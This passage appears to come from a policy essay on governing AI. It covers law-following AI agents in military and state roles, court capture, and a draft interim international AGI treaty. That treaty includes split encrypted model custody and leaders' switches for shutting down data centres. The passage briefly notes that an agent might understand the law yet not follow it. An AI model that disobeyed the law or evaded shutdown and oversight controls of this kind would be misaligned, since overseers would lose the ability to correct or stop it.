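South Korea's martial law decree of 2024 shows how much it matters whose reading of the constitution AI soldiers follow. Soldiers that followed the president's reading would have helped close the Assembly, while soldiers that correctly predicted the Constitutional Court's ruling would have refused, since the court later unanimously removed the president over the decree. A panel could hardly have met in the two and a half hours between the decree and the Assembly's vote.

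The agents therefore need a rule for what to do until a panel decides. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion that military AI could stay out of an unclear constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. That seems the safest option, as long as the country still has enough of them.

Requiring AI agents to follow predictions of what courts will decide gives little protection after someone has captured the courts. In El Salvador, agents following such a prediction would have accepted the president's re-election. O'Keefe and colleagues would forbid agents to count on bribery or intimidation when predicting a ruling, but a government can often capture a court through lawful appointments.

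A follow-up report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), discusses whether the agents should follow the law's text or its purpose. In the United States in 1928, an agent that followed the text might have allowed wiretapping, as the Supreme Court did, while one that followed the purpose might have refused to take part. Workshop participants also discussed how strictly the agents should obey, since people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws.

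The agents would have legal duties without being legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025) calls this the proposal's central innovation. Some workshop participants worried that it would distract attention from the companies that build the agents. Others thought an agent accused of breaking the law would need some rights, such as a right to appeal.

Lack of legal skill is no longer the main obstacle to having AI systems enforce a constitution. The workshop report notes that o3, an OpenAI model, earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025, and today's models are much stronger. But the report treats alignment as unsolved, and an agent that understands the law perfectly might not follow it.

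### Keeping human revision possible

Governments can also agree in advance that an arrangement is temporary. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty, also by MacAskill, under which a group of mostly democratic countries would develop AGI together. The treaty is explicitly interim, and members would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, and one of his aims is to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

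The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough for most decisions. Major decisions, including what goals to give the AI, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

The draft's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which also began with interim agreements, in 1964. Its members hoped to bring permanent ones into force by 1970 but took until 1973. The United States, which started with about 61 per cent of the votes, accepted a limit of 40 per cent. This is encouraging evidence that a dominant country may give up some control roughly on schedule.

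A country that controlled AGI might be much less willing. MacAskill's own argument about lock-in escape velocity implies that five years in charge could be enough to secure the next ten. The treaty therefore needs a default that the leading country would dislike, such as ending the project's authority if the members cannot agree. The draft includes tools that might make such a default enforceable. If it proves technically possible, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted AI model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two thirds of them agreed. Leaders of all the founding members would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

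National drafters can apply the earlier advice to put expiry dates on grants of power but not on limits on power. An AI system's duty to refuse unlawful orders limits what a government can do, so it belongs in the top tier of the constitution. The system's authority to enforce rules against people is a grant of power, so it should lapse after each election unless the new parliament renews it. Courts should be able to suspend that authority between elections, and the system should have no power to stop people from campaigning to amend or replace the constitution.

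Letting an AI system's authority expire is a real option only if the country can manage without the system. The constitution could require human officials to run the courts, the police and the electoral service without it for several days each year. If officials could not manage without the system, parliament would have to renew its authority however badly it had behaved.
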